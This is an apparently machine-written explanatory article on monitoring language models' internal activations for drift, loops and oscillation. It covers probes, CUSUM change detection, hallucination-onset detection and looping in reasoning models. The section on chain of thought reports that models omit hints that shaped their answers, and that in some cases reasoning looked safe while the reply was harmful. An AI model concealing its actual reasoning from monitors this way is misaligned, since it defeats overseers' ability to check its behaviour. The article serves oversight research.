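# Monitoring how an AI system's internal state changes over time: detecting drift, loops and oscillation, and what it costs

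## What an internal state is and what it means for it to drift or oscillate

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its internal state is the many thousands of intermediate numbers, hidden from users, that it computes before producing each token. Monitoring that state means reading some of these numbers at successive moments and checking them for problems such as a lasting shift away from the model's normal range or an endless return to the same few states. These changes sometimes appear inside the network before they appear in its text, and the text leaves out part of the computation that produced it.

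### From tokens to activations

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer starts by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers; engineers call this conversion the embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The other part, a small feed-forward network usually abbreviated to MLP, works on the current token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the state after layer ℓ is

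$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It contains the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and each layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token.

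Monitors usually read the residual stream because it is the only channel through which a standard transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition. The stream is still not easy to decode, because many signals have to share the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about a hundred times as many neurons in the layers below layer 25 of a 50-layer model as there are dimensions in the stream.

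At the top of the stack, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds it into the bottom of the stack to produce the next one.

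Within the network, information travels up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a late layer back down to an early one. It can return to the early layers only through the generated text, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. This matters a great deal for monitoring because one unlucky word can alter every state that follows it. A tendency can also sustain itself through the text, when a state produces a sentence that leads to a similar state.

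### Which clock

The ordered series of states over the steps being watched is a trajectory, and a step can be several different things.

The shortest time step in an ordinary model is one token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) scores the state at every token the model generates. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer step, averaging the final-layer activations over each sentence to get one state. For conversations, the natural step is a turn. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a reply and follows the result for up to 15 turns.

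Looped language models pass their state through the same block of layers several times for each token, so each iteration can also be treated as a time step. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write one iteration as $h^{(t+1)} = \Phi(h^{(t)})$ in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, where Φ is the repeated block. Some researchers also treat the layers of an ordinary transformer as time steps, as in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026). But each of those layers has its own weights, so a state that returned to an earlier value would not then go through the same changes again.

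A model can be steady on one clock and unsteady on another. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight looped models. In two of them, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the state came to rest within the iterations on practically every token. Yet 52 percent of Parcae's answers to adversarial prompts and 36 percent of Rec-OLMo's counted as broken text, largely because the models kept repeating themselves. Every single token settled, and the sequence of tokens went round in circles. (The two measurements come from different prompt sets, so they describe tendencies of the models and not the same answers. Both models also lack instruction tuning, which makes repetition likelier.)

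### Drift, loops, oscillation and settling

Movement alone is no sign of trouble. A layer that left the residual stream unchanged would have done no work, and a model whose state stayed put from token to token would have nothing new to write. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the state at layer *l* travels between adjacent tokens,

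$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert$$

and, in the same way, how far it travels between adjacent layers at one token. In reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, correct solutions tended to involve more movement than incorrect ones. The gap was largest in mathematics and science and small in subjects such as history and law. Models without reasoning training showed little of it. Longer answers are more often wrong, so length could have explained the result, but in one model the signal held up among answers of similar length. This is a correlation, and the models were small. It is still enough to rule out the crudest monitor, one that raises an alarm whenever the state moves a lot, because that monitor would tend to flag the good runs.

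So each kind of trouble needs a definition and something to compare against.

Drift is a lasting movement of the internal state away from a specified baseline, which has to be a sample of the model behaving normally. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 replies from each model in its default role as an assistant, and another 1,200 for each of 275 other characters. They averaged the activations, subtracted the mean of the role-playing replies from the default mean, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A conversation drifts when its replies move away from the assistant end of that axis and stay away, so one odd reply followed by a recovery is not drift. The choice of normal sample also matters, because a request to write in a particular author's voice moves the state away from the assistant end too, and that is often harmless.

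A loop is a repeated return to nearly the same states in the same order. Duan and colleagues compared activations at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in one cycle and the next. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Deep in a loop, the similarity came close to 1 and the distance between the vectors shrank towards zero. Any two occurrences of "But" have somewhat similar activations, even in ordinary text from the same model, so only similarity above that baseline counts as evidence of a loop.

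Oscillation is repeated swinging between two or more states or answers, whether or not the swings die out. It overlaps with a loop, since a steady alternation between two states is a loop of length two. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) has models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on, and measures how closely each version matches the one two steps earlier. The same comparison works on activations. A sentence that never changed would also match its version from two steps earlier, so to count as oscillation, the difference between neighbouring steps must stay large compared with the difference across two steps.

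Settling means that the changes between successive states shrink until they are small by a stated test. The baseline is the start of the same trajectory. Olszowiec and colleagues divide the average size of the last steps by the average size of the first ones and call a token settled when the ratio is below 0.25. (They say that a token that fails this test "drifts", which is not drift in the sense above.) The test compares the last five steps with the first five in a model that runs 16 iterations, but only the last step with the first in a model that runs six, which is rather weak evidence. The test is based on the idea of a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself, so that further passes change nothing. A low ratio over a short run doesn't show that the state has reached a fixed point. It also doesn't guarantee anything about the answer. In Huginn, another of the looped models,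 nearly all tokens settled, although the most likely next token changed about 1.5 times on average during the run.

### What a monitor can read

The raw activation keeps the most information and is the hardest to use, being thousands of numbers without labels. Most monitors reduce it.

A projection is a single number that measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction. To compute it, the monitor multiplies the activation, entry by entry, by a vector of length one in that direction and adds up the products. This takes little compute, but it misses everything at right angles to the direction, which can be a lot. Lu and colleagues found that even their whole set of persona directions, not just the Assistant Axis, accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies.

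A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. They collect activations from labeled cases, such as harmful and harmless replies, and fit the classifier, which then gives a probability for each new activation. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Scores also vary a lot between tokens. In the experiments of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, they changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking a running average or a running maximum steadies the scores but can hide brief changes.

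Projections and probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder requires less of this. It is a second network that approximates an activation using a few active features from a long list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a feature as a computational variable represented in activations. Researchers usually work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. A monitor can then track which features switch on and off.

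Output entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. Duan and colleagues found that it drops towards zero when a reasoning model enters a loop. But it is just as low when a model copies out a phone number, so low entropy by itself is a weak sign of a loop.

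The last reading is the written chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It is the easiest to inspect, and it carries information. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a long serial calculation has to pass through the text, because later layers have no other way to send results back to the early ones. But the record is incomplete. Each token is one choice from a vocabulary, while the vector behind it has thousands of entries, most of which don't show up in the text. Shorter calculations can also take place entirely in activations.

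Training is another reason for gaps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the chain of thought as a representation that training shapes to produce a rewarded output. This process doesn't require the chain of thought to inform a reader. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, solely to save tokens, and had another model rate how fully and legibly the reasoning accounted for the answer. On a set of hard science questions, the rating fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

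Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such pressure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which models kept writing out reasoning long after their answer was fixed. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) notes that the visible text can also distort what influenced an answer. For harmful requests, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the reasoning looked safe but the final response was harmful in 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

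### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a probe scores nine conversations for drift. The model drifted in four of them, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five normal ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe catches three of the four drifting conversations, a detection rate of 75 percent. It also flags one of the five normal ones, a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but also loses one of the three detections.

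AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the drifting conversation scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs of one drifting and one normal conversation, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Many papers call it AUROC and give it as a percentage.

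How a monitor uses the history can affect this score a lot. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.72 from probes that read only the last token, and 0.925 from probes that took the maximum over the whole text.

A probe with a good AUC can still make a disappointing alarm. On the hard cases, where the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, the probes caught about 40 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If ten replies in a thousand were hard cases, the monitor would raise about four correct alarms and fifty false ones. It also matters whether the false-positive rate is counted per conversation or per token. A rate of 1 percent per conversation is quite good, but 1 percent per token means about ten false alarms in every thousand-token answer.

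### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can establish different things about whether such monitoring works. Mathematical theory gives limits on how fast and how reliably any detector can tell a real change from noise, provided the data fit the assumptions. Controlled experiments can show what triggers a loop or a drift, but only in the models and tasks tested. Researchers can also inspect the states of looped models directly at each iteration and find orbits and resting points, though finding one does not show that it affects the answer. Case reports show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

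The remaining kinds deal mostly with the resources and trade-offs of monitoring. Storage accounting calculates how many bytes a full history takes up, where a full history means every activation at every watched layer and step. Measurements on running systems give the delay, extra computation and false alarms in use. Comparison tests run different monitors over the same trajectories, some with the full history and some with a summary. Only these tests can show directly what the summary has lost.

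## Theory of telling a lasting change or a cycle from noise

A monitor's activation scores vary even when the model is behaving normally, so one high score is weak evidence of a lasting change or a cycle. A long run of slightly raised scores or a recurring pattern can be much stronger evidence. Statisticians have worked on detecting lasting shifts since the 1950s, and dynamical systems theory covers cycles. Both bodies of theory rest on assumptions that language models don't quite satisfy.

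### CUSUM

In the basic model of change-point detection, the observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ come from a distribution $f_0$, which describes normal behavior, until an unknown moment when they start coming from another distribution, $f_1$. The monitor receives the observations one at a time and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm. In the classical version, the designer knows both distributions and the observations are independent.

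A lasting change can be too small to see in a plot of the data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulated such a change by moving the mean of a series with a standard deviation of 1 from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. Checking each observation separately against a limit, as Shewhart charts do in factory quality control, wouldn't help much either, because nearly every value after the change would also have been ordinary before it.

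Adding up the evidence works better. Each observation gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio

$$Z_i = \log \frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}$$

which is positive when the observation is more probable after the change than before it. The scores are negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards. A plain running total of them therefore slopes downwards until the change and upwards from then on, and the evidence for a change is the height of the total above its lowest point so far. This height equals the largest sum anyone could get by starting the count at some past step, so it already allows for every possible moment of change.

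The monitor doesn't have to store the old totals to know the height. If the new score takes the total below its previous minimum, there is a new minimum and the height is zero. Otherwise the height just changes by $Z_i$. Writing $S_i$ for the height gives

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + Z_i), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

with an alarm as soon as $S_i$ reaches a threshold $b$. This is CUSUM, the cumulative sum procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Its whole memory is one number.

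When $f_0$ and $f_1$ are normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the score simplifies to

$$Z_i = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(X_i - \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2}\right)$$

In practice, then, the monitor subtracts a reference value halfway between the two means and adds up what is left.

Suppose that a probe scores seven successive turns of a conversation, that the reference value is 0 and that the threshold is 2:

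| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The alarm comes at turn 6, although no single score is above 0.9. The small rise at turn 2 has no lasting effect because the next score cancels it. The plain running total is lowest after turn 3, so the change most likely started at turn 4, which gives a delay of two turns.

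A more cautious rule requires two crossings in a row, and the alarm then comes at turn 7. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests such rules on probes for language-model failures, requiring 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row. Requiring longer runs removes isolated false flags, so the threshold can be lowered without adding false alarms, and the probes then flag more tokens. But an alarm that requires *m* flags in a row can't come until *m* − 1 tokens after the first of them, and in these tests the first alarm came no earlier than without the rule. Such a rule is less necessary with CUSUM, because the sum usually reaches the threshold only after sustained evidence.

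### Delay against false alarms

In the simulation of Xie and colleagues, a threshold of 2 produced an alarm 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would also have produced a false alarm at step 112, long before the change. Any detector has to trade detection speed against false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the average number of steps a monitor runs on normal data before it raises one. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of that average, so the rate is per step, not per conversation.

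The terms of the trade are quite favorable. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used CUSUM to detect when a reasoning model has settled on an answer. They set out the standard result that the time to a false alarm grows like $e^b$, while the delay grows only in proportion to $b$. Adding 1 to the threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer at the cost of a fixed number of extra steps. (Other researchers have applied the same sum to models whose reasoning goes round in circles.)

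There is also a limit that no detector can beat. If false alarms come on average at least $\gamma$ steps apart, and are rare, the worst-case average delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average score per step after the change. It measures how much evidence each observation supplies, in units called nats. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the minimax version of the problem, in which the aim is to make the worst-case delay as short as possible. Later proofs showed that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal, by Lorden's measure of delay, at every false-alarm rate.

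For a shift in the mean of $d$ standard deviations, $D = d^2/2$, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 25 steps for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and nearly 1,400 for a shift of 0.1. (The simulated alarm came much sooner because its threshold was low and would have caused more false alarms.) Few conversations last 1,400 turns, so if a score moves by only a tenth of its normal spread, no rule that reads it once per turn will reliably detect the drift before the conversation ends. The monitor needs a score that moves more relative to its normal spread, or more readings per turn that are not copies of one another.

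### The start of a hallucination as a change point

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated this limit for a real language-model failure. A hallucination here is a passage that human annotators marked as unsupported in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts. The calculation uses a model with two states, faithful and hallucinated, in which the probability of each state at the next token depends only on the current state. A faithful token has a 0.44 percent chance of being followed by a hallucinated one. A hallucinated token has a 90.7 percent chance of being followed by another, so the average hallucination lasts about 11 tokens. The onset resembles a change point because these two rates differ so sharply.

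The detectors read 33 features per token, including statistics of the text and the probabilities the generator gave its words. None of the features are activations. Itkin estimated that the features supply 3.5 nats per token after the onset. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is therefore $\ln 100 / 3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

The actual detectors were much slower. A small recurrent network, which updates its own state at every token, combined with CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average, counting only the 24 percent of onsets it caught. A gradient-boosted classifier that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens but caught 40 percent. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector caught less than a third of onsets, which doesn't match this result. A linear classifier took 30.8 tokens. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average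 rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

With a delay of 11.5 tokens, the alarm tends to come after a typical hallucination has ended. The permitted false-alarm rate was also high. The texts are about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is more than one per clean text. Limiting false alarms to one in every hundred clean texts would require roughly 10,000 tokens between them, which doubles the theoretical minimum delay to 2.6 tokens and would make the real detectors slower too.

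Most of the gap comes from the score, the recurrent network's output, which supplies only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token. This alone would raise the delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the output makes no difference because the threshold has to be rescaled with it. Itkin also added a feature that compares the text with fresh samples from the same generator. The feature contained new information but did not make the trained detector faster. One reason may be that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ more in the spread of their features than in their averages, and a running sum mainly detects differences in averages. The remaining factor of two arises because neighboring scores are strongly correlated and detection happens within a short stretch of text.

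The linear classifier and the best detector were 19 tokens apart. A better score for each token accounted for about 13 of those, and using history by adding up the scores accounted for only 4.5.

The minimum of 1.3 tokens is a rough estimate. It assumes that the features are normally distributed and independent, and a different estimator gives 1.6. Correlated tokens provide less new evidence than independent ones, so the true minimum is probably higher, and the true gap smaller than the ninefold gap in the results. Itkin concludes that the true gap is larger, which seems to be a mistake. Even if the minimum is modestly wrong, the detectors still perform poorly because they miss most onsets.

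### Fixed and moving baselines

CUSUM requires a definition of normal behavior, which can change over time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish between abrupt changes, smooth changes, periods in which old and new behavior alternate, and changes that reverse when old behavior returns. A monitor can compare the latest data with a fixed sample from the past, a sample that keeps growing, or a past window that moves forward with time.

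A fixed baseline treats a legitimate change of subject as drift. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) demonstrates this with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. It takes the first two turns of a dialogue as an anchor and measures how far each later turn lies from it. Turns that the researchers had replaced with noise lay at an average distance of 0.88, but untouched turns averaged 0.70 because the subject of a conversation changes. The AUC for telling noise from untouched turns was 0.83. If the distances follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two averages would flag more than a quarter of the untouched turns.

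A baseline taken from other conversations or runs can also mislead, because healthy runs can differ from one another. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) monitors the activations of a small model during further training. Its three healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within any of them. Thresholds set on two runs gave false alarms on the third every time, even though they allowed for 12 to 20 standard deviations of noise. Measuring each run against its own starting point worked better. Real damage raised an alarm within 60 training steps, while false alarms took at least 140. However, the researchers chose this fix after seeing the first results, and they had only three healthy runs.

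A moving baseline removes most of these false alarms, but also some true ones. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves that a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate only until the window contains nothing but shifted data, after which the rate returns to normal. The same holds for CUSUM with a moving baseline, which keeps only the evidence it built up during the changeover. The proof assumes independent observations, which the paper's simulation doesn't have, but the mechanism doesn't depend much on independence.

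Slow drift may never raise an alarm if the baseline moves with it. Suppose a score rises by 0.002 standard deviations per step and the baseline is the average of the previous 200 steps. The average lags about 100 steps behind, so the score stays 0.2 standard deviations above it, far below an alarm limit of 3. After 2,000 steps the score has moved by 4 standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, it would have crossed the limit at around step 1,500.

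The simulation by Helm and colleagues shows both failures. Five agents answered questions whose correct answers changed over time. A fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while a 200-step moving baseline mostly didn't. When one agent switched to a stock phrase over 10 steps, the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When the switch took 800 steps, most readings stayed within the limits. Changing the window length doesn't remove the problem. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows suit sudden changes but can miss gradual ones, and that large windows can miss rapid ones.

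Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow departure. That seems right to me if the monitor has only the score, since legitimate change and slow departure can then look identical. A better approach is to choose a score that ordinary changes of subject don't affect, and to compare it with a fixed baseline. The Assistant Axis is an attempt at such a score, although a request for a literary voice also shifts it.

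### Fixed points and cycles

A state that swings evenly around its usual average doesn't change that average. The running sum of its deviations rises and falls and may never reach the threshold, so detecting cycles requires other methods.

Suppose that one rule produces each state from the one before, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$. In a looped language model, $F$ is the repeated block of layers, with the text so far held constant. What happens close to a fixed point $h^*$, where $F(h^*) = h^*$, depends on the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the state on each entry of the next state. A small deviation $\delta_t$ from the fixed point develops as

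$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t$$

$J$ multiplies deviations along certain directions by a number, called an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks the deviation by a tenth at each step, and one of 1.1 makes it grow. A negative eigenvalue makes the state alternate between opposite sides of the fixed point, which is an oscillation of period two.

Complex eigenvalues produce rotation. They come in pairs, $r(\cos\theta \pm i\sin\theta)$, and each pair belongs to a plane in which the deviation turns through the angle $\theta$ at every step while its length is multiplied by $r$. Take a quarter turn with 5 percent shrinkage:

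$$J = 0.95\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A deviation that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, 0.95), then (−0.90, 0), (0, −0.86) and (0.81, 0). A monitor that reads only the first coordinate gets 1, 0, −0.90, 0, 0.81. The swing halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95$, or about 13.5 steps, which is more than three full turns. Over 16 iterations, this state would fail the settling test of Olszowiec and colleagues, with a ratio of about 0.6 against their limit of 0.25, although it is converging to a fixed point. In a noisy system, each random disturbance starts a new spiral, so the swinging never quite stops.

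A stable cycle is different because it persists without any disturbance. States that start near it end up on it. A one-dimensional example is the rule $x_{t+1} = -2\tanh(x_t)$, where tanh levels off at 1 and −1. It has a fixed point at 0, but the eigenvalue there is −2, so small deviations change sign and grow. Starting from 0.1, the values are −0.20, 0.39, −0.75, 1.27, −1.71 and 1.87, and soon alternate between about 1.92 and −1.92. Larger starting values end up at the same pair. Each value in the pair is a fixed point of the rule applied twice. In general, a cycle of period $k$ consists of fixed points of $F$ applied $k$ times, and it is stable if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of this $k$-step map are smaller than 1 in size. Researchers have also found orbits in the states of real looped models.

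### Comparing states *k* steps apart

A monitor can find a cycle without knowing $F$ or its Jacobian. The two-step comparison that reveals an alternation between two states extends to any period $k$:

$$D_k = \text{average of } \lVert h_t - h_{t-k} \rVert$$

If the states repeat every $k$ steps, $D_k$ is close to zero while $D_1$ stays large. These are the typical distances for some simple trajectories, with the damped case starting from a deviation of 1:

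| Trajectory | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn, no shrinkage | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Quarter turn, 5% shrinkage | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| Random scatter | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Steady drift of 0.5 per step | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

A cycle of period 4 also repeats at lags 8 and 12, so the smallest lag with a clear dip gives the period. Some rotations don't complete a turn in a whole number of steps. For example, a state that turns 100 degrees per step returns exactly to its starting point only after 18 steps. A monitor that tries many lags is also more likely to find a dip by chance, so each lag needs a stricter threshold. The method needs more memory than CUSUM because the monitor must store the last $k$ states or compressed versions of them.

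### The search for slow points

Fixed points are hard to find by hand in a network with many dimensions. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a search for recurrent networks. It looks for states at which

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2$$

is as small as possible. Where $q$ is zero the state is a fixed point, and where it is merely small the state is a slow point, near which the network lingers. The Jacobian there then describes the motion nearby. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), works through three trained networks: a three-bit memory, a generator of sine waves and a device that averages its last two inputs. In each case the slow points and their Jacobians were enough to work out how the network did its task.

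The method spread to networks that process text. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts the search for fixed points from 10,000 states that a network passed through while classifying the sentiment of reviews. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses the method. A theorem supports the method near a fixed point, where the linear approximation has the same qualitative behavior as the real network. But *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out that the theorem excludes fixed points with an eigenvalue of size exactly 1, as in a rotation that neither shrinks nor grows.

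The search for fixed points doesn't carry over easily to language models. The sentiment study searched with the input set to zero, but a language model has no natural equivalent of an empty input. Every new token changes the rule $F$ and therefore its fixed points. The theory fits best when the text doesn't change, such as while a looped model iterates on one token.

### Where the assumptions fail

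Successive scores from a language model are strongly correlated. In Itkin's experiment, the recurrent network's score had a correlation of 0.94 from one token to the next. Correlated noise produces long runs of high scores by chance, and CUSUM then counts the same evidence many times. If the scores had been independent, adding 1 to the threshold would have made false alarms about 2.6 times rarer. Judging by the detector's actual false alarms, the higher threshold made them only about 4 or 5 percent rarer.

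In theory, CUSUM can be adapted to dependent observations. Xie and colleagues describe a version in which each score takes account of all earlier observations, and the formula for the delay keeps its form with a different constant. This version requires the probability of each observation given the whole past, both before and after the change, which nobody knows for activations. Xu and colleagues argue that CUSUM stays reliable on their reasoning data because it still detects a shift in the mean under mild dependence. Their argument concerns eventual detection and doesn't restore the $e^b$ rule for false alarms, so the threshold has to be set by running the monitor on many normal conversations.

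The input keeps changing as well. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that users adapt their prompts to earlier replies, and that tools and retrieved documents also alter the model's later input. In the simulated conversations of *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), scores for behavioral traits changed with the message and with the persona in the system prompt. Such a conversation has no single $f_0$. Ideally, a monitor would test whether a state is unusual for the particular input, but this takes far more normal data than testing whether it is unusual overall.

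Usually $f_1$ is unknown too, and the behavior after a change may keep changing. A trained classifier can supply a substitute for $Z_i$, as in Itkin's experiment, but only for failures that resemble its training examples. Another approach is to try a family of possible distributions for $f_1$ and use the one that fits best. Except in special cases, such as a short list of candidates, the resulting statistic has no simple step-by-step update, so the monitor has to store and revisit earlier observations, usually a window of recent ones, instead of keeping a single number.

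## Controlled experiments on reasoning that runs in circles

Repetition in a reasoning model is easy to recognize once it has started but much harder to predict. Duan and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on both recognition and prediction. They wrote problems that provoke loops, examined the activations of models that were looping, and built a CUSUM detector to predict loops before they start. Later studies have tested parts of this work on other models, with mixed results.

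### Problems that provoke loops

The LoopBench benchmark has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks (square roots, long division and Newton's method) require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning in grids with obstacles, and logic puzzles about who knows what. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and every prompt includes an instruction for the model being tested to show every step.

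On these problems, models either repeat the same digits for more than 500 tokens, called a number loop, or keep repeating the same sentences, called a statement loop. In one statement loop, Qwen3-32B repeatedly found two valid solutions to a liar puzzle, wrote that such a puzzle should have only one, and went back to look for its mistake, using the same words each time.

These are the loop rates at a typical temperature setting (temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token):

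| Type of model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% |
| 3 open base models | 14–21% | 0–2% |
| 5 open instruction-tuned models | 18–25% | 0–3% |
| 6 models used through an API, thinking on | 4–19% | 0–5% |
| The same 6, thinking off | 7–19% | 0–1% |

Number loops occur in every type of model, while statement loops occur mostly in open reasoning models. Lower temperatures usually increase looping. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.1, 62 percent at 0.6 and 19 percent at 1.0. But some models, such as Phi-4-reasoning, looped more at 1.0 than at 0.6.

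The problems themselves may cause some of the loops. One problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, followed by 700 decimal zeros, so a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping even when it answers correctly. A Tower of Hanoi problem limits two of its 18 disks to a single move each. Only the largest disk can be moved just once, because every other disk has to move out of its way and then back on top of it. The problem therefore has no solution, and a model that keeps retrying it can't make progress.

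### How a loop forms

Statement loops tend to start when the model has no solution and keeps starting over, with sentences that open with "But", "Wait" or "Maybe". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping runs with 50 others and found that these words were most frequent, and received the largest share of the model's attention, just before the text began to repeat.

The internal states start to loop before the text does. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentence states of each run into 200 clusters and tracked how the run moved between them. Before the first repeated sentence, the run was already cycling among a few clusters. For example, the states for "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" fell into the same cluster. This makes early warning seem possible, but the evidence is plots of individual runs from two models, which can't show how often it happens. A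 healthy run that checks its work also returns to earlier clusters.

Once the text starts repeating, attention helps keep the repetition going. The two models attend mostly to the first few tokens and to roughly the last 128. As copies of the same sentence fill the recent text, they receive more of the attention, which makes another copy more likely. Output entropy collapses at this point, and activations at the same word become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Number loops can start without an impasse, because a long row of zeros in a square root is enough to fill the recent text.

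Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tested the role of attention in loops. They used adversarial prompts to provoke loops in five reasoning models and shifted the attention weights during generation towards the pattern of normal runs. The average loop rate fell from 37 to 27 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Attention therefore seems to sustain loops, though most still occurred after the change.

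Some models enter loops much more often than others. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, look for the cause in training. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers to problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's behavior perfectly, it would loop just as rarely.

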